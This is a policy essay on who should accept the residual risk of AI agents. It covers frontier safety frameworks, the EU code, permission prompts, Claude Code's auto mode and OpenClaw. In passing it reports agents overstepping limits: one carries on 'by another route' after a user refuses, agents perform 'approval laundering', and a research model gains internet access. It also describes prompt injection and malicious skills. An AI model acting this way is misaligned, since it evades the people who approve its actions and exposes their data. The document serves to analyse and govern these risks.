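Some of an agent's risks exist in the language model before anyone builds an agent on it. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A retailer that runs a refund agent on such a model cannot properly accept that risk, because a criminal could use the same model to break into a hospital's network, and neither the criminal nor the hospital has any connection with the retailer.

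The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models have their own leaders decide whether to accept residual risk. They set this out in policies called frontier safety frameworks, which twelve companies published after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The frameworks cover extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model. Other policies cover ordinary fraud and most privacy breaches.

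### Risks that come with the model

A developer's decision affects every agent that uses its model. If a new version is easier to manipulate, every agent that switches to it becomes easier to manipulate. A deployer can disconnect its own agent, but only the developer can withdraw the version or add a safeguard for everyone. If people can download the model and run it themselves, even the developer can't withdraw it.

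Some risks also arise before a model has a deployer. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Nobody outside the company was using that model, so only OpenAI could have decided whether to continue the work.

The developer also holds most of the evidence about the risk. It knows how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and what the safeguards missed, and it keeps some of this secret because publication could help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, and that nobody can reduce those risks to precisely zero. On this view, the people who control the size of the risk should decide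 whether to accept what remains.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Four large developers arrange the decision in broadly similar ways.

| Framework | Who prepares the case | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which in some cases must approve |
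| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | OpenAI's leadership | A board committee on safety and security; the board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | The company's own staff | An "appropriate" corporate governance body | No separate body named for the release decision |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board |

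Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to naming an authorizing official. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, runs the policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. This officer and the chief executive make the final determination on each of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes on its models every three to six months. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The two normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, only after deciding.

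The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in the policy's third version, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that a risk report lets Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. This is an odd form of risk acceptance, because Anthropic can approve its own contribution to a total it considers too high.

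Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. For a model at the "High" level of capability, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk before release. For a model at the "Critical" level, such as Astra, they must also do so during development.

At Microsoft, the staff who recommend a release must argue that they have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its marginal benefits outweigh "any residual risk", and that the company can deploy it securely. Weighing benefits against residual risk resembles the benefit-risk analysis done by medical device makers, but Microsoft's wording leaves open whose benefits count, while ISO's definition of benefit excludes the maker's revenue. Microsoft also lets its executive officers delegate the final decision, which NIST forbids authorizing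 officials to do.

### Safety cases and review at each stage

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case makes the signer's task easier in one respect, because it sets out the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion, and someone who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest step.

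Google DeepMind already required safety cases for its most dangerous models, and OpenAI has moved towards using them since the summer of 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

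In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases as part of a staged review, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release to customers. During research, the company has to contain the model. When staff use it, the company has to watch what the model does with access to company systems. After release, the company also has to deal with millions of strangers, some of them hostile. A single approval at release would come too late for the first two stages.

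OpenAI's stages partly address the main criticism by Feakins and colleagues. They found that safety cases for AI mostly rest on tests of a finished model, whereas in other industries the argument starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence. If developers write the argument at the end, it can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. The stages bring earlier decisions under review, but OpenAI still writes the argument and judges it.

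### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show it meets them by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers "systemic" risks, which are roughly the extreme harms in the companies' own frameworks.

Signatory developers must define in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Their criteria must include measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developers add a safety margin, then judge both each risk and the overall risk. They may proceed only if they find these risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risk, restrict the model or withhold it.

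The code also separates four responsibilities that a company might otherwise give to one executive. A person or group, such as a board committee, oversees how the company manages risk. Senior executives own particular risks, others support and monitor those executives, and internal auditors or outside assessors check that the process works. The code goes further than the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not specify how senior the person judging residual risk must be.

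OpenAI published its own version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet both the code and a Californian law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is within that level, the company records why, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. It considers at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, has the oversight role, but the framework names no owner for any particular risk.

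The framework also has a useful rule for uncertainty, under which OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. But the framework gives no figure for an acceptable probability of harm, and its tiers mostly describe capabilities in words. The code allows both, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

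### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al.) compared all twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. It gave supporting passages and reasons for every score.

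Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall was in things that at least one competitor had already promised to do.

The median score on governance was 20%, and a company that copied the best practices of its peers would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Anthropic scored 75% on the criterion for a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

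The scores measure written commitments, and a company could act more or less carefully than its framework requires. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and their criteria come from a model of good practice that some of them had helped to write. These limitations do little to weaken the finding about risk officers, since a framework either describes such a person or does not.

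Some of the documents have changed since. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, introducing the risk reports, and in April gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's 34% therefore applies to an older policy. OpenAI added its governance framework in May and by August was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A broader assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index can't show whether the new documents would score better on the earlier criteria, because it covers much more than frameworks.

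### The company that sets the limit gains from the release

A developer's leaders write the criterion for acceptable risk, decide whether their model meets it, and earn money if it does. A medical device maker has the same conflict of interest, but an outside body can refuse to certify its riskier devices. No equivalent body has to approve a frontier model before release. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but that power is most useful once the model is on the market.

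The law can even encourage companies to keep their frameworks vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If the framework says the company "may consider" pausing, instead of promising to pause at a stated level of risk, the company can hardly violate it by continuing. Stelling and colleagues found such language in most frameworks, and no company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

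In aviation, the regulator sets the risk limit. European and US authorities require that any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems be extremely improbable, which their guidance puts at about one in a billion for each flight hour. They derived this figure from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that tenth among them.

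1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

A manufacturer still does most of the analysis, since it knows the aircraft best, but it can't decide that a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable. By contrast, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment (a model secretly pursuing the wrong goals everywhere) is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can dispute the reasoning, but they have no agreed limit to compare this claim with.

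Developers can fairly answer that no regulator could calculate such a limit for AI today, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to aviation's millions of flight hours. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the science lacks a stable consensus and that most AI risk standards were written for systems with a narrow purpose. They sort the field's open problems into three kinds: questions on which experts disagree, conflicts between new AI practices and established risk management, and accepted practices that companies fail to carry out. The lack of a numerical limit is largely a problem of the first kind. Letting the developer choose its own limit is a problem of the second kind, which a regulator could address without a number, for instance by specifying which safeguards a model must have once it reaches a given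 capability.

The aviation calculation also begins with a total risk and divides it, whereas developers using frontier frameworks usually assess risks one at a time and rarely in total. OpenAI has separate tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It is still working out how to assess a fourth category, manipulation, and describes no step for combining the four. Suppose a developer accepts any category with less than a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, and estimates each of the four at 0.5%. All four would pass, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2% a year.

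1 − 0.995^4 ≈ 0.02

The leaders would have accepted twice their own limit without discussing it. The same can happen across companies. If five developers each add half a percentage point of risk and each considers its own share marginal, together they add 2.5 points that nobody has accepted as a whole. Anthropic does better because its risk reports must include an overall assessment and, when it relies on marginal risk, a comparison of its models with competitors'. The EU code's requirement to judge overall risk should push other signatories the same way, although it applies to one company's model at a time.

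### Reviewers, published reports and boards

One reply developers give to the charge that they judge themselves is that they publish their reasoning. Anthropic's August report, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, disclosed that the filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months and gave the company a worse safety rating than in February. A company would rather not advertise such things, so their inclusion is good evidence that the reports are more than advertising. But readers find out about a decision only afterwards, when they can no longer affect it.

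Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that an ordinary reader would miss. In February, Anthropic judged that there was very little risk from its models automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. An authorizing official who received a package with that evidence would have good reason to ask for more evidence.

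However, Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted that it had not done so for the August report when that came out. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so the chief executive has normally already decided.

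OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside the company in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Even with full access, these assessors would be advisers, like the control assessor in NIST's procedure, and could not refuse a release.

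OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by management, and Anthropic's board must approve any report that depends on marginal risk. Directors are less likely than product managers to have bonuses that depend on a launch date, but they still answer for the company's success and rely on management for most of what they know. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, but the people an AI catastrophe would harm did not choose its members or the directors.

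Leaders sometimes decide against their commercial interest. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This counts against the claim that developers will always approve their own products, but an outside limit is still needed because the same leaders can end the pause when they choose. Anthropic seems to agree. It writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and Amodei has proposed laws on risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

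### What the decision settles for the refund agent

If the developer of the refund agent's model has approved that model under a framework like OpenAI's, the retailer can reasonably rely on the approval for the risks it covers. The retailer's head of operations does not have to work out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and would have no means of doing so.

The approval settles almost nothing about refunds, because OpenAI's framework only covers harms of at least $1 billion from a single incident. With refunds capped at $1,000 a day, the retailer can lose at most $30,000 in a month.

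$1,000,000,000 / $30,000 ≈ 33,333

The fraud would reach that scale only if more than 33,000 retailers each lost a full month's maximum in the same incident. A leak of customer addresses would also normally fall outside the framework, even if it badly affected a person hiding from a violent former partner. The developer may well test for prompt injection and publish the results, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. Those results belong in the retailer's authorization package as evidence, but they do not show that anyone has accepted the risk of connecting that model to this refund tool.

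The retailer could still learn from the developer's decision by asking which version of the model the approval covers, which safeguards the developer assumed would stay on, and what would cause the developer to reconsider. If the software firm has turned off one of those safeguards to make the agent faster, the developer's approval may no longer apply to the product the retailer bought.

A refusal by the developer's leadership has much more effect than an approval. If the developer withholds a model, neither the software firm nor the retailer can use it, whatever risk they are willing to take. After a release, the software firm still has to assess its agent, and the head of operations has to decide whether to let that agent pay out the retailer's money.

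## The view that the user should decide

Someone who sets up an AI agent to sort their own email has no head of operations to approve it. The model's developer has judged only the extreme risks, and unless the agent is high-risk, the EU's AI Act doesn't require its provider to judge the rest. On this view, because the user decides whether to switch the agent on, the user is also the right person to accept the risk that remains.

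### What users know about their own risk

Agents in Windows 11 can ask for access to six folders, including Documents and Pictures. One person's Documents folder holds recipes, and another's holds a draft divorce settlement. Microsoft doesn't know what each folder holds, so a single rule would be too strict for one person or too lax for the other.

People also differ in what they will tolerate. Suppose an agent saves its user five hours a month but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of deleting a folder. A user with a backup could restore the folder in an hour, so the expected loss is a few seconds a month. But a user whose folder holds the only copy of 2,000 hours' work could lose all of it.

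1/1,000 × 2,000 hours = 2 hours a month

On these averages, both users gain from the agent. But the second might reasonably refuse it, because the average loss of two hours comes from a small chance of losing a year's work. Someone else in the same position might reasonably accept that risk. A provider has no good way to make this choice for either of them.

A private user also gets most of the benefit, and can leave the agent off if the risk seems too high. Someone who risks their own files for their own convenience has no conflict of interest, while the people who decide under the other approaches all do, because they or their companies gain while some of the harm falls on others. We normally let adults take such risks with their savings and hobbies, and it would be odd to require an official's signature before someone could automate their own calendar.

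### Agents that people run themselves

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, is the clearest case. People install it themselves and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. It began as a hobby project, and anyone can download it, so there is no company between the software and the user, whereas the software firm is between the refund agent and the retailer.

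*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the risks such a user accepts. By default, the agent has all the privileges of the account that installs it, so it can read any file that person can, including the keys it stores for other services. In a shared Slack channel, it may follow instructions from anyone present. By late April 2026, one database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high and over ten critical, although its maintainers had fixed many. By mid-February, researchers had also found 824 malicious "skills", add-ons that extend what the agent can do, on a public marketplace.

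Singapore does not tell people to avoid OpenClaw. The Cyber Security Agency's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) acknowledges "real productivity benefits" alongside serious risks. IMDA describes a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful, and lets users decide how to balance the two. But it adds that accepting the risk "should be an intentional decision", not the result of overlooked default settings.

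That condition is demanding. IMDA advises running OpenClaw on a separate device, keeping it away from financial transactions, attempting forbidden actions to check that the limits hold, and moving its logs out of a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. A careful hobbyist could do all of this. IMDA also recommends sending the agent's outside connections through a proxy that enforces a policy, and having a separate service insert passwords without exposing them to the agent. Few people who want help with their calendar could set that up, and those who can't are running a riskier agent than the one IMDA describes.

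### Terms, warnings and prompts

Most people get their agents from a company, which can pass risk to them in several ways. The broadest is a clause in the terms of service that makes customers responsible for whatever an agent does under their account, so that one click on "I agree" covers every later action. Whatever its legal force, such a clause is weak evidence that the user has accepted a risk, because the user agrees before knowing what tasks they will give the agent or which tools it will have.

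In October 2025, Microsoft published *Experimental Agentic Features*, a notice about letting agents work in Windows 11, which it revised that November and December. Microsoft warns that AI models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs", and that prompt injection could lead an agent to steal data or install malware. It recommends that people read the information and "understand the security implications of enabling an agent on your computer". Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes a blunter version, in which Microsoft tells people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications".

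Critics objected that Microsoft had described the danger without explaining how to avoid it. Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks* reports that Microsoft declined to provide details when an Ars Technica reporter asked how users could keep their devices from being compromised. The criticism is slightly unfair to the current notice. Microsoft leaves the feature off by default, explains how to turn it off again, and in later preview versions lets people choose whether each agent may open the six folders always, only after asking each time, or never. But someone who wants to use the agent still gets no advice on how to recognise a document designed to attack it.

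The permission prompt is the narrowest way to ask a user to accept risk. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a long time asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users see prompts much more often than terms and warnings, and prompts have the advantage that the user knows the task and can see the proposed action.

### Singapore's framework for agents

End-user responsibility is one of the four parts of Singapore's national guidance on agents, which the country's digital ministry announced at Davos (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The other parts cover limiting an agent's powers in advance, keeping humans accountable, and technical controls.

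The title of the fourth part of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, now in version 1.5) suggests that users take on some of the risk, but most of the text is about what organisations owe their users. It distinguishes people who interact with an organisation's agent, such as customers with a question, from people who use an agent in their own work. Under the framework, an organisation should tell the first group that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data, and which human to contact if it malfunctions. Staff who work with agents need the same information and also training, for instance in how agents commonly fail.

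IMDA expects users to act responsibly, for example by double-checking the information an agent gives them. Users may also set their own approval thresholds, based on their risk tolerance, in addition to the organisation's limits. If a company requires approval for purchases above $500, a cautious employee could ask to approve everything above $100. IMDA does not suggest that a bolder employee could raise the company's limit to $1,000.

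The organisation should decide whether the residual risk is "of a tolerable level and can be accepted". Singapore's position is therefore more cautious than the phrase "end-user responsibility" implies, because it gives users duties and some choices but not the authority to accept that risk. This works for agents that organisations deploy, which are the framework's subject, but IMDA offers only advice to someone running OpenClaw at home.

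### Whether a click amounts to consent

A user who clicks "allow" has consented to a risk only if they had the relevant information, understood it, could realistically have refused, and would bear the harm themselves. Doctors need similar consent before operating, although a patient can also ask questions of someone who has studied the procedure for years.

Users already lack some of the information they need to judge the risk. Microsoft names the attack but doesn't say how often it succeeds, and a published rate would apply only to a particular model and setting, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. Permission prompts can be just as uninformative about single actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One example is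 "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code is in the script.

Sometimes no description of an action would be enough for the user to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may not be in the action itself. If an agent has copied a confidential figure into a summary, a later request to email that summary looks harmless to anyone who has forgotten the first step. The paper also cites Wang's research on "approval laundering", in which the agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved.

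### How people answer permission prompts

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

These figures don't prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts. The same users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task. Some of those rejections must be about what the user wants rather than safety, but they show that people read what the agent shows them when the question seems worth answering.

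A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

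With a sample this large, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points. The setting matters more, because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk and may have been less careful than someone protecting a real project. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that replaces most prompts. Even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

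The decline over a session fits what users do elsewhere. Eighty of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* involved users who had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

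*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. It should therefore not be treated as a sign of growing trust in the agent. A system that learned from past approvals and asked less often could be learning from people who had stopped reading the requests. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still keeping within the limit they had tried to set.

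Closer supervision has drawbacks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative websites but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. It also cites Li and colleagues, who found that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them. In that situation, the user relies on the agent for the information they would need to distrust it.

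### Refusing, and taking risks with other people's data

Private users can often refuse easily, since they can do without an agent to sort their holiday photos, and Microsoft's feature is off by default. But only an administrator can turn it on, and the setting then applies to everyone who uses the computer. A parent could turn it on for a teenager, or one flatmate for another, without the other person's consent. That person could still set each agent's access to their own folders, if they knew the setting existed.

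Refusal becomes harder as agents replace other ways of getting things done. A customer can decline to deal with a shop's agent only if the shop still employs someone to answer the phone. Rahmat Lim's *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) reports that a working group of Singaporean lawyers warned that consumers and others with little bargaining power may end up accepting most of the risk if the market decides who bears it. They would accept it because every provider offered similar terms, so their acceptance would be weak evidence that they found the risk tolerable.

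A user may also be choosing between two bad options. In October 2026, Microsoft introduced a way to confine agents on Windows. Its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, begins from the complaint that customers feel they must either give agents unrestricted access or do without much of the benefit.

Private use often satisfies the last condition. If an agent deletes the only copy of the user's novel, the user bears the loss. But a user's mailbox also contains other people's messages. IMDA notes that OpenClaw usually relies on an outside company's model, so it may send emails and files to that company without the user's knowledge. A friend who once wrote to the user about an illness has not agreed to that. Like the retailer's customer who never wrote to the support desk, the friend is an affected third party, and the user cannot consent on the friend's behalf.

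The user therefore has wide authority over their own money and files but only narrow authority over anything they hold for other people, and most personal agents handle both.

### When the user is an employee

Few of these arguments apply at work. A support-desk employee gets little of the money the refund agent saves and may have been told to use the agent. If it pays a fraudulent refund, the retailer loses the money, and the employee has no more authority to accept that loss than to give the money away.

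Singapore's IMDA framework makes senior managers responsible for deciding which uses of agents to permit and what data the agents may reach. Ordinary users have to complete their training, follow the company's policy and report problems. As a rule of thumb, employees should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves, so that they cannot use it to get around their own limits.

A programmer who chooses "don't ask again" on a work computer can still increase the company's risk by changing what the agent may do to the company's code, perhaps without anyone else noticing. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers who hated "babysitting approval prompts" but whose company considered it too dangerous, on security and legal grounds, to let them skip the prompts. One engineer, Kai, now uses the automated check for all of his own coding but returns to reviewing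 each action when the work involves other teams. This is a sensible rule, but it relied on Kai's own judgment about when to review the agent's actions.

Employers can make the choice centrally instead. According to Anthropic, the healthcare company Garner Health used managed settings to make the automated check the default for all 550 of its employees. Whoever approved that setting accepted a risk on the company's behalf. Under NIST's procedure, the record of the decision would have included that person's name and an expiry date.

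Leaving the decision to users can also be unfair to employees. A company that records every approval has a log linking employees' names to actions that later went wrong. If it also judges those employees by how many requests they clear in an hour, it comes close to holding them accountable for a risk their managers chose. IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take over each decision. Approving every request in two seconds is a sign of a badly designed job at least as often as it is a sign of a careless reviewer.

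### Asking less often and limiting the damage

Supporters of user choice can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that it counts against bad prompts. People who face hundreds of trivial questions will stop reading them, so providers should ask fewer and better ones.

One option is to let software handle the routine cases. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to check each risky action, and Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026. In the experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so also asking a human about every command would have added almost no protection.

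Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking users to confirm actions doesn't make them safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. On a smaller set of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, Anthropic found that an earlier version of the check missed 17%. In those cases, the check usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore says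 auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and asks users to "stay aware of residual risk".

Because auto mode is now the default, a user who never opens the settings runs the agent with a residual risk that Anthropic considered tolerable. This is probably safer for most people than the old prompts, but by IMDA's standard the user hasn't made an intentional decision. Anthropic has made the choice for them, though they can change the setting.

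For the decisions that remain, an agent could ask once about its plan and again only before departing from it, since people scrutinise plans much more than single commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action, because a wrong answer matters much less if they can. Dayos, a company described in Singapore's framework, uses an agent for its own IT requests and sorts them by risk and reversibility. The agent completes the 60% that are minor and reversible, such as password resets, with only the requester's confirmation. An engineer must approve its solution for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the riskiest 10%.

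Users could also set rules before the agent starts, when they have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a software background write such rules in plain language, and a simulated agent then tries to do more than they asked. The experiment measures how much overreach the rules block, how many prompts users see and how much time they spend. The prompts and time matter because rules that require approval for every action would bring the fatigue back.

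The most reliable replies are limits that work whether or not anyone is paying attention. Someone who gives a shopping agent a prepaid card with $100 on it can lose at most $100, whatever the agent reads on the web. If an agent moves files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, the user can undo its mistakes. With limits like these, the user can understand the worst outcome without knowing how prompt injection works, so their consent means much more. But the provider has to build most of these limits, and they don't work for every harm. For example, a spending limit doesn't stop an agent from leaking a letter, and nobody can undo the leak.

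### The refund agent's human operator

The retailer might ask a support employee to approve everything the agent does. IMDA lists payments and outgoing messages among the irreversible actions that may need approval, and these are most of what the refund agent does. If the agent answers 20,000 emails a month and the employee spends 30 seconds checking each reply, the checking takes 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job.

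Approving only the refunds is cheaper but may still not be worth it. Suppose the agent issues 600 refunds a month and the employee earns $20 an hour.

600 × 30 seconds = 5 hours, costing $100

One attack a month still gets past the filter and costs $400. If the employee catches 13.6% of these attacks, as the testers did, the expected saving is about $54 a month.

$400 × 13.6% ≈ $54

The retailer would spend $100 to save $54. Support staff may be better at judging refunds than testers are at judging commands, but they would have to catch at least a quarter of the attacks for the prompts to save as much as they cost.

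Now suppose the employee reviews only refunds above $200, and each month ten of these are genuine and one is fraudulent. Spending five minutes on each, with the order history on the screen, takes 55 minutes and costs about $18. If the employee catches half the fraud, the retailer saves $200. Attackers will eventually learn to ask for $199, so the threshold should apply to a customer's total refunds over the month. The $1,000 daily ceiling also has to stay in place to limit attackers who use several accounts.

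The retailer can also make it possible to cancel a refund. Its finance team already checks refunds within two days, so the software could hold each payment until that check is finished. A fraudulent refund that the team recognises would then cost nothing, but genuine customers would wait up to two days longer.

| What the agent wants to do | Control | What the employee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about delivery | The retailer reviews a sample of replies afterwards | Nothing beforehand |
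| Refund a customer up to $200 in a month | The payment waits for the finance check | Whether to report anything suspicious |
| Refund a customer more than $200 in a month | The employee must approve it | Whether the claim matches the order |
| Look up a different customer's record | The software blocks it | Nothing |
| Use a new tool or data source | The head of operations must authorise it again | Whether to ask for it |

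The employee accepts no residual risk in any of these rows. The head of operations should add to the acceptance record an estimate of how often the employee's approvals will fail.

In the fourth row, the employee rightly has no choice. If the agent had access to the customer records, it might ask to look up an old order and, ten minutes later, to send a reply that includes the delivery address. Both requests would look like ordinary support work, and an employee who approved them could send one customer's address to another without noticing. The employee has no right to accept that risk for the customer whose address would be sent.

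## How senior the person who signs must be

A support employee is too junior to accept the refund agent's risk on the retailer's behalf, but the support-desk manager, the head of operations or the chief executive could plausibly do it. US government policies differ on how senior the person must be. NIST's procedure reserves the decision for a senior authorizing official. Since April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, has told them to let officials much closer to the work accept AI risks. The US military requires someone of higher rank to accept a larger risk.

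### What a senior signature costs

The refund agent saves the retailer $15,000 a month, or about $500 a day. If the chief executive takes two weeks to read the authorization package, the delay costs $7,000, which is more than the $4,800 the retailer expects to lose to fraud in a year.

$500 × 14 = $7,000

The problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose the retailer runs 300 of them and authorises each for 90 days at a time, and each proper review takes two hours. One executive would spend about 2,400 hours a year on reviews, which is more than a full-time job.

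300 agents × 4 reviews × 2 hours = 2,400 hours

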